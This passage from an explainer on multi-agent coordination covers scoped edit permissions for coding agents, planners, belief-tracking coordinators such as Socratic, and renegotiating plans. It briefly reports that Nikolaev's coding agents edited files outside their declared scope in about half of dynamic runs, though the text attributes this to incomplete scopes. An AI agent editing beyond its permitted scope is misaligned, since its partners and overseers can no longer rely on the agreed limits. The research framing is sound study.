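Muku also tested real models. In one test, an agent replaces an invoice's dollar field with a cents field while a partner writes code that adds up invoices using the old field. The two changes merge without a conflict, but the total is wrong. With Claude Opus 4.8, the merged code failed in all 15 runs without coordination and all 15 with warnings, but worked in all 15 with the planner. The planner also succeeded in all five runs with GPT-5-Codex and in three of five with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

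This comparison doesn't show that planning ahead made the difference. The agent learned from the warning only that a partner might be editing something, while the planner told it exactly which new field to use. A late but detailed warning might have worked too.

In a separate test, all five agents stayed out of the file they were told to leave alone. Nikolaev's agents, by contrast, went outside their declared scope in about half of the dynamic runs. The most likely reason is that their scopes didn't include everything the tasks required. Muku wrote the scopes by hand for simple, known tasks, whereas a language model wrote Nikolaev's before anyone had started on the code.

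### A coordinator that looks for conflicting beliefs

Editing permissions work best when the team can write the plan down. In other teams, members may have different ideas of what the plan is. Zhang (2024), in *Effective Teamwork Using a Theory of Mind Over Plans*, explains that this often happens when agents differ in how well they know the task and can't see one another's actions.

An agent inside the team can deal with such differences. The algorithm in *Adaptation and Communication in Human-Robot Teaming to Handle Discrepancies in Agents' Beliefs* (2023) lets a robot either adapt its actions to its partners' beliefs or send a message to correct the difference. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues at MIT presented an assistant that estimates what each team member thinks the plan is, including what they believe about one another, and intervenes when the plans conflict. MIT AeroAstro describes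 the assistant's decisions as risk-bounded, meaning that it tries to keep the chance of failure below a set limit.

Deciding whether to intervene is another break-even calculation. Suppose a coordinator watches two robots approach the doorway, and each interruption takes 15 points off the team's score. If both robots plan to go, the team will get −20. Telling one to wait raises this to 10 before the deduction, a gain of 30, so the interruption is worthwhile. If both plan to wait, interrupting would gain only 10, so the coordinator should leave them alone. It should also leave them alone if it thinks there is only a 40% chance that both will go and otherwise expects them to pass safely, because the expected gain is then 0.4 × 30 = 12, which is less than 15.

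Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Socratic*, use a similar rule to coach teams of people. The system learns a model of how the team behaves, then uses Bayesian updates to infer what each person currently intends. *Socratic* intervenes if

best expected result − expected result with the inferred intentions > c + δ,

where c is the cost of interrupting and δ here is an extra safety margin. It then asks the team to pause and recommends the best plan. In two experiments with pairs of people, this improved their performance with few interruptions, and participants found the system helpful and trustworthy.

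A coordinator has an advantage over agents that predict each other separately because it can give everyone the same recommendation. But it still has to guess what the members believe, and a wrong guess can mislead the whole team at once. Like the agents with a fixed list of partner types, the MIT assistant can consider only the beliefs its designers supply. The researchers hope to have it generate new hypotheses as it works and to reduce the computation it needs.

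### When the plan has to change

Commitments are hardest to use when agents discover the right division of work only by doing it. This seems common in software. In 62% of projects in the AECP runs with Claude Opus 4.6, an agent revised an interface that a partner depended on. The undeclared edits in Nikolaev's trial suggest the same, since most were in files that the planner had already linked to the task.

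AECP lets the owner change an agreement and requires the affected partners to adjust. Everyone can keep working, but partners may have to rewrite code. The dynamic version of Claim Plane protects partners from unexpected changes, but abandons the whole run when an agent needs to make such a change. Dunbar and Murray's vehicles are somewhere in between, because each can make a small change at every update without the others' approval.

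Nikolaev proposes a similar allowance for coding agents. When an agent needs to make an undeclared edit, the program would first classify the edit as a small extension of a declared change, a newly discovered dependency or something the agent has no reason to touch. It would then check the edit against the partners' current work and decide whether to allow it, make the agents take turns, ask for a new plan or refuse. A third of the blocked edits in declared files were close enough to a declared part that they might count as small extensions. Nikolaev hasn't yet tested how many of the stopped runs the allowance would rescue.
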